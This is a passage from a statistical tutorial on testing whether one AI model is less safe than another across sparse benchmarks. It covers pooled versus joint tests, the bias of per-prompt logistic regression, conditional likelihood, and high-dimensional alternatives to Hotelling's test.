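A calibrated joint test checks for any difference on any benchmark, in either direction. Developers usually want to know only whether the candidate is less safe overall. The Mantel–Haenszel test addresses this narrower question for 2-by-2 tables. According to LibreTexts' *Cochran Mantel Haenszel Test*, its purpose is to find a consistent difference in proportions across repeated tables.

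Let $x_i$ be model A's failures on benchmark $i$ and $t_i$ the failures of both models together. If the models are equally safe, A's expected share is $t_i/2$. The test adds up the deviations from this share before squaring:

$$\frac{\left[\sum_i(x_i-t_i/2)\right]^2}{\sum_i t_i(2n-t_i)/\{4(2n-1)\}}.$$

The statistic has one degree of freedom however many benchmarks there are. The normal approximation applies to the total deviation, so it can be accurate even if every benchmark is very sparse. For paired prompts, the analyst treats each prompt as its own table with $n=1$. Prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing, each discordant prompt adds 1/4 to the denominator, and the formula reduces to McNemar's $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ for the pooled counts.

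The earlier example had 30 benchmarks with two discordant prompts each. If model A has a 70% chance of being the one that fails on each discordant prompt, the joint test, which needs at least 20 agreements to reject, detects the difference with a probability of only 22%. The pooled test uses all 60 discordant prompts and rejects if either model fails on at least 39 of them. Its power is 84%, even though its size is only about 3%.

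Suppose instead that A fails on 90% of the discordant prompts in 15 benchmarks and 10% in the other 15. The joint test detects these differences almost 99% of the time. The differences cancel in the pooled totals, so the pooled test rejects in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

Agresti and Yang observed the same advantage for a test aimed at the right pattern. Their directed test has one degree of freedom and checks for a steady trend between two ordered variables. Its false positive rate stayed near 5% in all the sparse tables. For a weak trend and 50 observations, its power rose from 18% in tables with two rows and three columns to 28% in tables with ten rows and ten columns. The power of Pearson's general test fell from 13% to 5% over the same range. They warn that the directed test is unsuitable if the association doesn't run steadily in one direction.

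The joint likelihood ratio statistic for paired prompts splits exactly into two parts, one for each kind of evidence. The first is the statistic for the pooled counts, which has one degree of freedom. The second is a remainder that measures how much the benchmarks differ in which model appears safer. If $r$ benchmarks have discordant prompts, the remainder nominally has $r-1$ degrees of freedom, but in sparse data it needs a simulated cut-off, as $W$ does.

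Data from Kübler and colleagues show how much the remainder can matter. They compared Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with a version that has 8-bit weights, on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Only compressed model fails | Only original fails | $W_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 79 | 83 | 0.10 |
| GPQA | 17 | 4 | 8.66 |
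| IFEval | 30 | 26 | 0.29 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 1.90 |
| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | 2.08 |
| MuSR | 10 | 3 | 3.98 |
| All six | 577 | 549 | 17.00 |

The pooled test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.21, which is not convincing evidence of a decline. The joint statistic is 17.0 with six degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. The chi-square approximation is reasonable here because even the smallest benchmark has 13 discordant prompts. The pooled counts account for only 0.7 of the 17.0, and the rest comes from differences between benchmarks. The compressed model has 13 more failures than the original on GPQA but 25 fewer on the much larger MMLU-Pro, which more than cancels the GPQA decline in the pooled counts. Because this was one of six compressed versions of the same model, the p-value of 0.009 is suggestive but not conclusive.

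A developer can test for such disagreement before pooling. *Testing the homogeneity of risk differences with sparse count data* (2018) develops tests of whether the gap between two event rates is the same across many sparse groups. But these tests have little power when benchmarks are sparse, so finding no disagreement is weak evidence that none exists.

In 1954, the statistician William Cochran recommended supplementing the ordinary chi-square test with tests aimed at particular departures. He pointed out that a significant result from the general test does not show how the data depart from the null hypothesis. A developer who follows this advice should plan the tests in advance and adjust for how many there are. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of their three combined tests rejects at 5%. This guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, although it was usually lower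 in their simulations.

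## Logistic models with one parameter for every prompt

Counts of discordant prompts are enough to compare two models that answer each prompt once. A developer who samples several answers per prompt, varies the system prompt or adds a third model needs a more flexible method, and the usual choice for pass-or-fail scores is logistic regression. It describes the log odds of failure, meaning the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing, as a sum of effects. For two models and prompt $i$,

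$$\text{log odds that A fails}=u_i+\beta,\qquad \text{log odds that B fails}=u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $\beta$ is the difference between the models, which is zero under the null hypothesis. Without $u_i$, the regression would ignore the pairing and treat two answers to the same prompt as unrelated. The analyst therefore adds an indicator column for every prompt, and the software estimates every $u_i$ along with $\beta$.

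With 500 prompts, this regression has 1,000 answers and 501 parameters. Another 500 prompts add another 500 parameters, so there are never more than two answers per parameter. This violates Wilks's theorem's assumption that the total number of parameters stays fixed, including those the analyst isn't testing. The output still looks like a routine test with one degree of freedom because the null hypothesis fixes only $\beta$.

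### Why the statistic doubles

For any given $\beta$, the value of each $u_i$ that maximizes the likelihood depends only on the two answers to prompt $i$. If both models pass, the probability of that outcome approaches 1 as $u_i$ goes to $-\infty$, whatever $\beta$ is. If both fail, the probability approaches 1 as $u_i$ goes to $+\infty$. Prompts on which the models agree therefore do not affect the likelihood ratio.

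On a discordant prompt there is exactly one failure, and the best $u_i$ makes the two fitted failure probabilities add up to 1. The two log odds are then equal and opposite, so $u_i=-\beta/2$. Model A's fitted failure probability is

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta/2}}{1+e^{\beta/2}},$$

and model B's is $1-p$. The outcome "A fails and B passes" has probability $p\times p=p^2$, and the opposite outcome has probability $(1-p)^2$. If only A fails on $b$ prompts and only B fails on $c$, the likelihood after maximising over all the difficulties is

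$$p^{2b}(1-p)^{2c}=\left[p^b(1-p)^c\right]^2 .$$

The expression in brackets is the likelihood for $k=b+c$ tosses of a coin, the basis of the earlier test on discordant prompts. Squaring a likelihood doubles its logarithm, so

$$W_{\text{prompt}}=4\left[b\log\frac{2b}{k}+c\log\frac{2c}{k}\right]=2\,W_{\text{disc}},$$

where $W_{\text{disc}}$ is the statistic based on the discordant prompts alone. This holds exactly for every data set. A discordant prompt is a single coin toss, but the regression counts it as two observations, A's failure and B's pass, after choosing $u_i$ to suit both.

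With many discordant prompts, $W_{\text{disc}}$ is close to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, so $W_{\text{prompt}}$ is close to twice such a variable. $W_{\text{prompt}}$ exceeds the cut-off of 3.84 when the chi-square variable exceeds 1.92, which happens 16.6% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the exact sizes for both statistics at this cut-off.

| Discordant prompts | Size, one parameter per prompt | Size, discordant prompts only |
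|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 16.5% | 5.1% |

The sizes fluctuate because counts change in steps. With more prompts, the sizes in the right-hand column get close to 5%, but those in the middle column get close to 16.6% instead.

The estimated difference between the models doubles too. The likelihood peaks at $p=b/k$, so $e^{\beta/2}=b/c$ and $\hat\beta=2\log(b/c)$, whereas the coin-toss likelihood gives $\log(b/c)$. The regression therefore squares the correct odds ratio. In the earlier comparison of Llama-3.1 with its 8-bit version, the compressed model alone failed on 17 GPQA questions and the original alone failed on 4. The odds ratio is 4.25, but a regression with one parameter per question would give 18.

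Most software gets a p-value by dividing the estimate by its reported standard error. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the standard error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the square of the ratio is again twice what it should be.

The error gets worse in a joint test. If each benchmark has its own $\beta$, every term in the sum doubles. For the six benchmarks in the Llama comparison, $W$ would rise from 17.0 to 34.0 and the p-value would fall from 0.009 to 0.000007. With 50 benchmarks and many discordant prompts on each, $W$ would have a mean of about 100 under the null hypothesis. The cut-off is 67.5, so the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 96% of the time.

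Medical statisticians know this problem from studies that pair each patient with a similar healthy person and compare their past exposures. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, show that the estimated odds ratio is squared for such pairs, and credit the result to Erling Andersen, who published it in 1973. He and Ouyang (2020), in *An Asymptotic Result of Conditional Logistic Regression Estimator*, cite proofs that the coefficients are still exactly doubled when the model includes other predictors that differ within pairs.

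### The Neyman–Scott problem

Neyman and Scott described the general problem in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948). They distinguished *structural* parameters, which affect an unlimited number of observations, from *incidental* ones, which each affect only a few. Here $\beta$ is structural and the difficulties $u_i$ are incidental. They showed that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong value of a structural parameter, even with unlimited data.

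In Neyman and Scott's example, an analyst uses one instrument to measure many quantities, $T$ times each, and wants to estimate the variance $\sigma^2$ of its errors. As the number of quantities grows, the maximum likelihood estimate tends to $\sigma^2(T-1)/T$, which is half the true variance when each quantity is measured twice. The analyst can easily correct this by hand, as Neyman and Scott acknowledged, but the correction is not part of maximum likelihood.

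Graded safety scores fit this example closely. Each prompt is a quantity that the two models "measure" once each, apart from a constant difference between them. If the analyst fits one difficulty per prompt and the errors are normal with equal variance, the likelihood ratio statistic is

$$2n\log\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-1}\right),$$

again exactly twice the paired statistic. Few analysts notice, because linear regression software normally uses an F test, which allows for the $n$ estimated difficulties and gives the same p-value as the paired t-test. Logistic regression has no separate error variance to correct in this way.

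*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. For two models and $n$ prompts, this ratio is $(n+1)/(2n)$, or about one half for any large $n$.

The bias doesn't always affect the quantity of interest, and Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, points out that Neyman and Scott never claimed it did. He simulated a tobit model, a regression for scores that pile up at a lower limit, as toxicity scores might at zero. With two observations per group, the estimated effects of the predictors were almost right, but the estimated standard deviation of the errors averaged 0.64 instead of 1.

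### Several answers per prompt

Sampling more answers to each prompt does reduce the error. Suppose the two models together give $T$ independent answers to a prompt, half of them each, and $t$ of these fail. If the models are equally safe on that prompt, model A's number of failures has the same variance as in the Mantel–Haenszel test,

$$\frac{t(T-t)}{4(T-1)}.$$

The regression instead uses $t(T-t)/(4T)$, because it treats the answers as independent with a known failure probability of $t/T$, even though it estimates that probability from the same answers. As the number of prompts grows, $W$ therefore tends to $T/(T-1)$ times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom.

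| Answers per model per prompt | Factor $T/(T-1)$ | Size of nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 16.6% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 5.6% |

The estimated difference also becomes more accurate with more observations. According to Breslow and Day, a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated at about 2.5 with two observations on each side, and the estimate is still about 4% too high with ten. The bias grows with the true difference, reaching about 15% for an odds ratio of 10 with ten observations on each side.

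Greene found the same pattern in simulations of a logistic model with two predictors and 1,000 groups. One coefficient had a true value of 1, but its average estimate was 2.02 with two observations per group, 1.38 with five, 1.16 with ten and 1.07 with twenty. Raising the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did nothing to remove the bias. A developer who has to use this regression and can afford 5,000 answers from each model would do better with 500 prompts answered ten times than with 5,000 answered once, at least as far as this bias is concerned. (For power and coverage, more prompts may still be the better use of the budget.)

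### Conditioning on the number of failures

One repair removes the difficulties from the likelihood altogether. Given that exactly one model fails on prompt $i$, the probability that it is A is

$$\frac{e^{u_i+\beta}}{e^{u_i+\beta}+e^{u_i}}=\frac{e^\beta}{1+e^\beta}.$$

The difficulty cancels, so multiplying these probabilities over the discordant prompts gives a *conditional likelihood* that depends only on $\beta$. This likelihood peaks at $\log(b/c)$, and its likelihood ratio statistic is $W_{\text{disc}}$. At $\beta=0$ each probability is one half, as in McNemar's exact test.

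Andersen (1970), in *Asymptotic Properties of Conditional Maximum-Likelihood Estimators*, turned this into a general method by conditioning on a statistic that contains all the information in the data about each incidental parameter. In the logistic model, this statistic is the total number of failures on the prompt, so the method also works with several answers or several models. He proved that, under regularity conditions, the resulting estimates converge to the true values and become approximately normally distributed.

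For pairs, the analyst can fit the conditional model with ordinary software by entering one row per pair, using the differences in the predictors and leaving out the intercept. Breslow and Day describe this method and apply it to 63 pairs of women from a study of endometrial cancer. In 29 pairs only the patient had taken oestrogens, and in 3 only the healthy woman had. The conditional odds ratio is $29/3=9.67$, with a likelihood ratio statistic of 24.45. Fitting one parameter per pair instead would have given an odds ratio of 93 and a statistic of 48.9.

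The method doesn't require measuring the difficulty of prompts or assuming how it varies across them. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012) recommends the method for this reason when twins share characteristics that the researcher cannot observe. The alternative, modeling difficulty with measured features such as a prompt's length or type of attack, requires choosing the right features and formula.

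Conditioning also has drawbacks. The effect of anything constant within a prompt, such as its language, cancels along with the difficulty. The analyst can still test whether the gap between the models depends on language, but not whether Hindi prompts cause more failures overall. Prompts on which all answers agree also contribute nothing to the conditional likelihood. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) proposes a way to recover some information from them.

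Even the conditional estimate needs enough informative prompts. Pfanzagl's *On the Consistency of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimators* studies the Rasch model, a logistic model from psychological testing with a parameter for each person and each question. It finds that no estimator converges to the truth unless the incidental parameters meet a certain condition. Some condition is necessary because if a developer keeps adding prompts so easy that both models almost always pass, the number of discordant prompts may never grow.

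The answers to a prompt must also be independent, given its difficulty. With one answer per model, the test requires only that discordant prompts are independent and that either model is equally likely to be the one that fails. With several answers, it requires the two models to have the same failure probability on every prompt. If two models were equally safe on average but weak on different prompts, their failures would cluster by prompt, and an analyst who wanted to test only the averages would get too many false alarms.

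He and Ouyang proved that duplicating each observation moves the conditional estimate back towards the biased ordinary estimate. They simulated 100 groups of three observations, with a true coefficient of 0.5. The conditional estimate averaged 0.504 on the original data, 0.630 with every observation entered twice and 0.765 with every observation entered ten times. The ordinary estimate was 0.801 in all three cases. A developer who runs a deterministic model ten times on each prompt and enters the identical answers as separate observations would bring back much of the bias and greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

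### Treating difficulty as random

Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* describes two solutions, conditional likelihood and a *random-effects* model. In a random-effects model, the analyst assumes that the difficulties $u_i$ come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and averages the likelihood over it instead of estimating every $u_i$. The mean and standard deviation of that distribution replace the $n$ separate parameters, however many prompts the developer adds.

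For two models with one answer each, this usually leads to the same test. At any difficulty, "only A fails" is $e^\beta$ times as likely as "only B fails", so the ratio stays the same after averaging over any distribution of difficulties. If the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, the normal version can match the frequencies of all four outcomes exactly. The estimate of $\beta$ is then $\log(b/c)$, and the likelihood ratio statistic is $W_{\text{disc}}$. If the models rarely or never fail together, the fitted standard deviation of the difficulties can drop to zero, and the regression then treats the two models' answers as independent.

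The two methods can differ when there are more answers or more predictors. A random-effects model can estimate the effect of a prompt's language and predict failure rates on new prompts, which is useful for larger comparisons such as the analysis of six language models discussed later. But the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of difficulty. In the standard version, the analyst also has to assume that difficulty is unrelated to the predictors. Chamberlain relaxes this second assumption by letting the distribution depend on the predictors.

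When both models answer every prompt, difficulty is unrelated to model identity by design. This no longer holds if one model's answers are missing on the hardest prompts, for example because it ran out of time. Other predictors can also be correlated with difficulty, which biases the random-effects estimates. Greene simulated data from a probit model, which is similar to a logistic model, with group effects correlated with two predictors that each had a true coefficient of 1. With eight observations per group, the random-effects estimates averaged 0.25 and 2.29. Estimating a separate parameter for each group gave 1.33 and 1.24, which are still biased but much closer to 1.

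### The rescaled chi-square for many predictors

A logistic regression can also have many parameters without prompt indicators. Suppose a developer tests one model on 4,000 prompts and tries to predict its failures from 1,200 measured features of the prompts. Sur, Chen and Candès studied this kind of regression in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*. They let the number of predictors $p$ and the number of observations $n$ grow together, with $p/n$ tending to a constant $\kappa$. They assumed that each observation's predictors are an independent draw from a multivariate normal distribution, that no predictor has an effect, and that each outcome is a fair coin toss.

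Under these assumptions, the statistic for testing one predictor tends to a factor greater than 1 times a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. Solving two equations numerically gives the factor, which depends only on $\kappa$ and is about 1.5 for $\kappa=0.3$. The same factor applies to a joint test of any fixed number of predictors.

Sur and colleagues checked the result with 4,000 observations and 1,200 predictors, collecting 480,000 p-values from 400 simulated data sets.

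| Nominal level | Plain chi-square | Bartlett correction | Rescaled chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The plain test's relative error is largest at the strictest level, which matters to a developer who tests many predictors with a strict cut-off for each. The rescaled p-values were also accurate when every predictor was randomly +1 or −1, and when there were only 200 observations and 60 normally distributed predictors.

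The theorem requires $\kappa<1/2$. With more predictors than this allows, some weighted combination of them will almost certainly separate all the failures from all the passes. The likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficients grow, so no finite estimate exists.

These results do not cover a regression with one indicator per prompt, so their factor does not apply to paired answers. An indicator column contains a 1 for the two answers to one prompt and 0 everywhere else, so its entries are not random draws for each observation. The difficulties are not zero either, since some prompts cause far more failures than others. With one answer per prompt from each of two models, the ratio of parameters to observations is $(n+1)/(2n)$, just above the limit of one half, where the theorem provides no factor. Yet $\hat\beta$ is finite whenever each model fails at least one prompt that the other passes.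 An analyst with only the output of this regression can halve both $W$ and $\hat\beta$ to recover the conditional results exactly. Dividing $W$ by 1.5 instead would give the test a size of about 9%.

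## More safety criteria than prompts

Hotelling's test has an exact cut-off only when there are more prompts than criteria. Evaluations can easily break this condition. For example, a developer with 30 expert-written prompts might score every answer on a rubric of 60 criteria.

### Why the test stops existing

Two prompts and three criteria are enough to make $T^2$ infinite. On the first two prompts of the invented table near the start, the differences in toxicity, privacy leakage and harmful advice were (0.10, 0.00, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.10, −0.05). Twice the toxicity difference plus the privacy difference is 0.20 on both prompts. This weighted score has a nonzero average and an estimated variance of zero, so its t-statistic is infinite. $T^2$ is the largest squared t-statistic of any weighted score, so it is infinite too.

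The same happens with almost any other numbers. The deviations of $n$ prompts from their average add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ directions. With $m\ge n$ criteria, at least one weighted score has the same value on every prompt, so the estimated covariance matrix $S$ has no inverse.

The likelihood ratio fails for the same reason. When every observation equals the mean of a normal distribution, shrinking the variance raises the likelihood without limit, so the maximum likelihood without the null hypothesis is infinite. If $m=n$ and the scores are continuous, the maximum likelihood under the null hypothesis is finite, so $W$ is infinite for every data set, whether or not the models differ. If $m>n$, both likelihoods are infinite and the ratio is undefined. In the example, the weights −2, 3 and 4 give a score of exactly zero on both prompts, so the likelihood is infinite even under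 the null hypothesis.

Software may still return a finite $T^2$. Pingouin, a Python statistics package, computes $T^2$ with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts $S$ only along directions in which the data vary and gives all other directions zero weight. For the two prompts above, this gives $T^2=0.012$, because it ignores the weighted scores that were constant across prompts, which made $T^2$ infinite.

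### Twelve features and two samples

This problem arises in *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often a model fails by testing it on a few prompts and borrowing results from models evaluated earlier, so it must determine which earlier models resemble the new one. An appendix compares several ways to do this. One runs a Hotelling test between the new model and each candidate, and keeps the candidates that the test cannot distinguish from the new model.

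Each model enters the test as a single vector of about 12 features. These are principal components, weighted combinations of the model's results on individual questions, chosen to retain 95% of the variance between models. The test compares

$$T^2=(\phi_*-\phi_i)^\top\hat\Sigma_{\text{combined}}^{-1}(\phi_*-\phi_i)$$

with a chi-square distribution, where $\phi_*$ and $\phi_i$ are the two models' vectors. Huang and colleagues report that the test had "no power" with 12 features and two samples and gave identical results for all candidates.

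What went wrong depends on the covariance matrix, which the appendix does not define. If it comes from the two vectors alone, it equals $\tfrac12\delta\delta^\top$ with $\delta=\phi_*-\phi_i$. This matrix has no inverse, and a pseudo-inverse gives

$$T^2=\delta^\top\left(\frac{2\,\delta\delta^\top}{|\delta|^4}\right)\delta=2$$

for every candidate, however different the models are. With 12 degrees of freedom the p-value is always 0.999, so the test keeps every candidate. This matches the reported behaviour.

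Estimating the matrix from all the models on a benchmark would hardly have helped. The experiments used 13 to 15 models per benchmark. With 13 models and 12 features, the same kind of algebra gives $T^2 = 24$ for every pair, with a p-value of 0.02. The test would reject every candidate at the 5% level, which is inconsistent with the reported lack of power. The first reading is therefore more likely, but only the code could show which is correct.

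Replacing the chi-square distribution with an exact one would not fix the test, because two vectors provide no usable information about how much 12 features vary. The developer would need repeated observations of each model, which could come from the individual question results used to compute the features, since each question gives a paired comparison. Even then, a failure to reject the null hypothesis would not show that two models are similar.

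The failed test reduced accuracy only slightly. With the test, the median error in the estimated failure rate was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 when the system used all other models and 3.2 when it chose models at random.

### Power falls before the limit

With slightly fewer criteria than prompts, the exact F test exists and has the correct size, but it has little power because its denominator has only $n-m$ degrees of freedom. With 40 prompts, increasing the number of criteria from 20 to 38 raises the 5% cut-off for $F$ from 2.12 to 19.5, and the cut-off for $T^2$ from 83 to about 14,400.

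Suppose the criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the candidate model is worse on each one by one standard error of the average difference, which is 0.16 standard deviations with 40 prompts. The table compares the exact F test with a test that adds up the squared average differences without inverting a matrix. Both columns come from noncentral F distributions.

| Criteria, with 40 prompts | Power, exact F test | Power, sum of squares |
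|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 41% | 53% |
| 20 | 45% | 76% |
| 30 | 32% | 89% |
| 36 | 16% | 93% |
| 38 | 10% | 94% |

Each new criterion adds evidence against the null hypothesis, but beyond about 20 criteria the F test loses more power from estimating the covariance matrix than it gains from the added evidence. *Testing the equality of multivariate means when $p>n$* (2019) derives the same optimum, half as many variables as observations, from a worst-case bound on the power of Hotelling's test.

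Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, explained the loss for two independent groups. They let $m$ and the sample size grow together. The same argument applies to paired differences with $m/n$ tending to $y<1$, and gives Hotelling's test a power of about

$$\Phi\left(-z_\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{n(1-y)}{2y}}\;\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off. For the sum of squares it gives

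$$\Phi\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{n\,\mu^\top\mu}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (Hu and Bai (2015), in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*, print $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ in the second formula.) If the criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, the two formulas differ only by the factor $\sqrt{1-y}$ in front of the signal. This factor is 0.71 when $m$ is half of $n$ and 0.22 when it is 95% of $n$.

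The formulas are more useful for comparing tests than for planning an evaluation, because they assume a weak signal and large samples. For 20 criteria in the table, they predict powers of 72% and 94% instead of 45% and 76%.

Bai and Saranadasa attribute the loss to the inverse of $S$. Even if the true variance is the same in every direction, the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated variance tends to $(1+\sqrt y)^2/(1-\sqrt y)^2$, where $y$ is the number of criteria divided by the number of prompts. This ratio is 3.7 when $y$ is 0.1 and 34 when $y$ is 0.5. In one of their simulations, $y$ was 0.93 and the ratio was about 3,039. The inverse gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variances, so noise in directions whose variances are underestimated can hide a real difference.

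### Adding up squared differences

Arthur Dempster had proposed a test without an inverse in 1958. Dempster, in *A High Dimensional Two Sample Significance Test*, takes the ratio of two mean squared distances, so the test works however many variables there are. For paired differences the statistic becomes

$$F_D=\frac{n\,\bar d^{\,\top}\bar d}{\mathrm{tr}(S)}.$$

If the null hypothesis holds and scores are normal, $F_D$ approximately follows an F distribution with $r$ and $(n-1)r$ degrees of freedom, where $r=(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. The quantity $r$ acts as an effective number of independent criteria. If the criteria are uncorrelated and equally variable, $r$ equals $m$ and the approximation is exact. Twenty equally variable criteria with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair have an $r$ of only 3.5. The analyst has to estimate $r$, and Bai and Saranadasa point out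 that Dempster's estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Their own test subtracts the expected value and divides by an estimated standard deviation:

$$Z=\frac{n\,\bar d^{\,\top}\bar d-\mathrm{tr}(S)}{\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n-1}\,B^2}},\qquad B^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{(n+1)(n-2)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(S^2)-\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{n-1}\right].$$

The test rejects when $Z$ exceeds 1.645. It does not require normal scores, but it assumes that each vector of differences is a linear mixture of independent components with finite fourth moments, and that no single direction accounts for much of the variance. Safety criteria may well violate the second assumption, because some answers are worse in every respect. For the 20 criteria with correlations of 0.5, one direction accounts for just over half of the variance. The normal cut-off then has a size of nearly 7% even if the analyst knows the covariance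 matrix, well below the 35% of the plain chi-square test.

Song Xi Chen and Ying-Li Qin later based a test on an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between two averages. For paired differences, their estimate is the average of $d_i^\top d_j$ over all pairs of different prompts. If the models differ, these products tend to be positive because the vectors tend to point the same way. This average equals Bai and Saranadasa's numerator divided by $n$, so for paired data the two tests differ only in how they estimate the variance. Chen and Qin's version matters more when each model has its own prompts, because it allows the models to have different covariance matrices and does not require $m$ to grow in proportion to $n$.

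All these sums depend on the units of the criteria. Vexler and Landsittel (2025), in *A Relativity-Based Framework for Statistical Testing*, simulated 25 observations of 15 variables, with a difference in only one of them. In one example, the data were normal and another variable had ten times the variance of the rest. Hotelling's test had 41% power, and a statistic proportional to $F_D$ had 22%. In another example, with heavy-tailed data and equal variances, Hotelling's test had 57% power and the other statistic had 84%. They attribute the reversal to the heavy tails, but the variances changed as well. For normal data with equal variances, the F distributions give powers of about 39% for Hotelling's test and 82% for the other statistic, so equal variances alone are enough to reverse the ranking.

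Dividing each criterion by its own estimated standard deviation removes the units and makes the statistic a sum of squared t-statistics, an approach that Hu and Bai credit to Srivastava and Du. However, this reintroduces a small bias that accumulates across criteria. Each squared t-statistic has a mean of $(n-1)/(n-3)$ rather than 1, so with 30 prompts and 60 criteria the sum averages 64.4 instead of 60. Even with uncorrelated criteria, a chi-square cut-off with 60 degrees of freedom would give a size of about 12%.

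### Looking for the largest difference

A sum of squares can miss a large difference on one criterion because the noise from the other criteria hides it. Tony Cai, Weidong Liu and Yin Xia proposed a test based on the maximum instead. In its paired form, the statistic is

$$M=\max_j\frac{n\,(\hat\Omega\bar d)_j^2}{\hat\omega_{jj}},$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is an estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and $\hat\omega_{jj}$ is its $j$-th diagonal entry. When there are more criteria than prompts, the analyst can only estimate $\Sigma^{-1}$ by assuming some structure, for example that most of its entries are close to zero. If the criteria are uncorrelated, $M$ is essentially the largest squared t-statistic.

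Provided the dependence between criteria is not too strong, the null distribution satisfies

$$P\left(M\le 2\log m-\log\log m+x\right)\to\exp\left(-\frac{e^{-x/2}}{\sqrt\pi}\right)$$

as $m$ grows. For 60 criteria the 5% cut-off is 11.6, or an absolute t-statistic of 3.40. This limit ignores the error in the estimated variances, which matters in the tails. With 30 prompts and uncorrelated normal scores, the actual size is about 11%. Using the t-distribution with 29 degrees of freedom raises the cut-off to 3.72 and restores the 5% size.

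With both tests calibrated exactly for uncorrelated normal scores of equal variance, 30 prompts and 60 criteria give the following powers.

| True difference between the models | Sum of squares | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error (0.18 standard deviations) on every criterion | 99% | 37% |
| 0.8 standard deviations on one criterion, none elsewhere | 47% | 75% |

A developer worried about a general decline in safety should therefore choose the sum, and one worried about a single new fault should choose the maximum. The developer has to choose before looking at the results, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

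### Regularised and projected tests

Sums of squares discard the information in the correlations between criteria. A regularised Hotelling test keeps some of this information by adding a constant $\lambda>0$ to every diagonal entry of $S$:

$$T^2_\lambda=n\,\bar d^{\,\top}(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\bar d.$$

The inverse now always exists. In a direction with estimated variance $l$, the weight is $1/(l+\lambda)$ instead of $1/l$, so a direction with zero estimated variance gets a large but finite weight. If $m<n$, the test approaches Hotelling's as $\lambda$ shrinks. For any $m$, its ranking of data sets approaches that of the plain sum of squares as $\lambda$ grows.

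The null distribution of $T^2_\lambda$ depends on the variances and correlations of the criteria, so no single F distribution applies in every case, and the analyst needs a large-sample normal approximation or a resampling method. An analyst who tries many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the smallest p-value gets too many false alarms. *The decomposite $T^{2}$-test when the dimension is large* (2024) argues that regularised tests are not asymptotically optimal when $m$ is proportional to $n$, because the estimated variances along different directions do not converge to the true ones.

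Projection reduces the number of variables instead. The analyst chooses $k<n$ weighted scores and runs Hotelling's test on them. If the choice does not depend on the data and the scores are normal, the F distribution with $k$ and $n-k$ degrees of freedom is exact. For example, a developer could average the 60 rubric items within six harm categories and use an F distribution with 6 and 24 degrees of freedom. Averaging preserves the signal and removes most of the noise when every item gets slightly worse. But if half the items in each category improve and the other half get worse by the same amount, the averages do not change and the test cannot detect the differences.

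The F distribution is no longer valid if the analyst chooses the projection by looking for differences. If an analyst picks the five criteria with the largest gaps out of 60, their squared t-statistics add up to more than 20 on average, even when the models are equally safe and the criteria are uncorrelated. The $T^2$ cut-off for five criteria and 30 prompts is 15.1, so the test would usually reject the hypothesis that the models are equally safe.

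### Reducing the dimension on separate data

Data splitting lets researchers use the data to choose the projection without invalidating the test. In their regression paper, He and colleagues randomly assign 30% of the rows to a screening part and 70% to a testing part. If there are too many criteria, they use the scores in the screening part to compute the weights for a few principal components. They then apply those weights to the testing part and run the likelihood ratio test there. For two models without covariates, this test is Hotelling's test on the components.

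A single split can give a lucky or unlucky p-value, so they repeat the procedure $J$ times. To combine the p-values, they use a rule by Meinshausen and others:

$$p_{\text{comb}}=\min\left\{1,\;(1-\log\gamma_{\min})\inf_{\gamma_{\min}<\gamma<1}\frac{q_\gamma}{\gamma}\right\},$$

where $q_\gamma$ is the value below which a fraction $\gamma$ of the p-values fall. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$ fixed in advance, the combined p-value would be twice the median. The factor $1-\log\gamma_{\min}$ pays for searching over $\gamma$. The rule allows for dependence between the p-values, which is necessary because all the splits reuse the same prompts.

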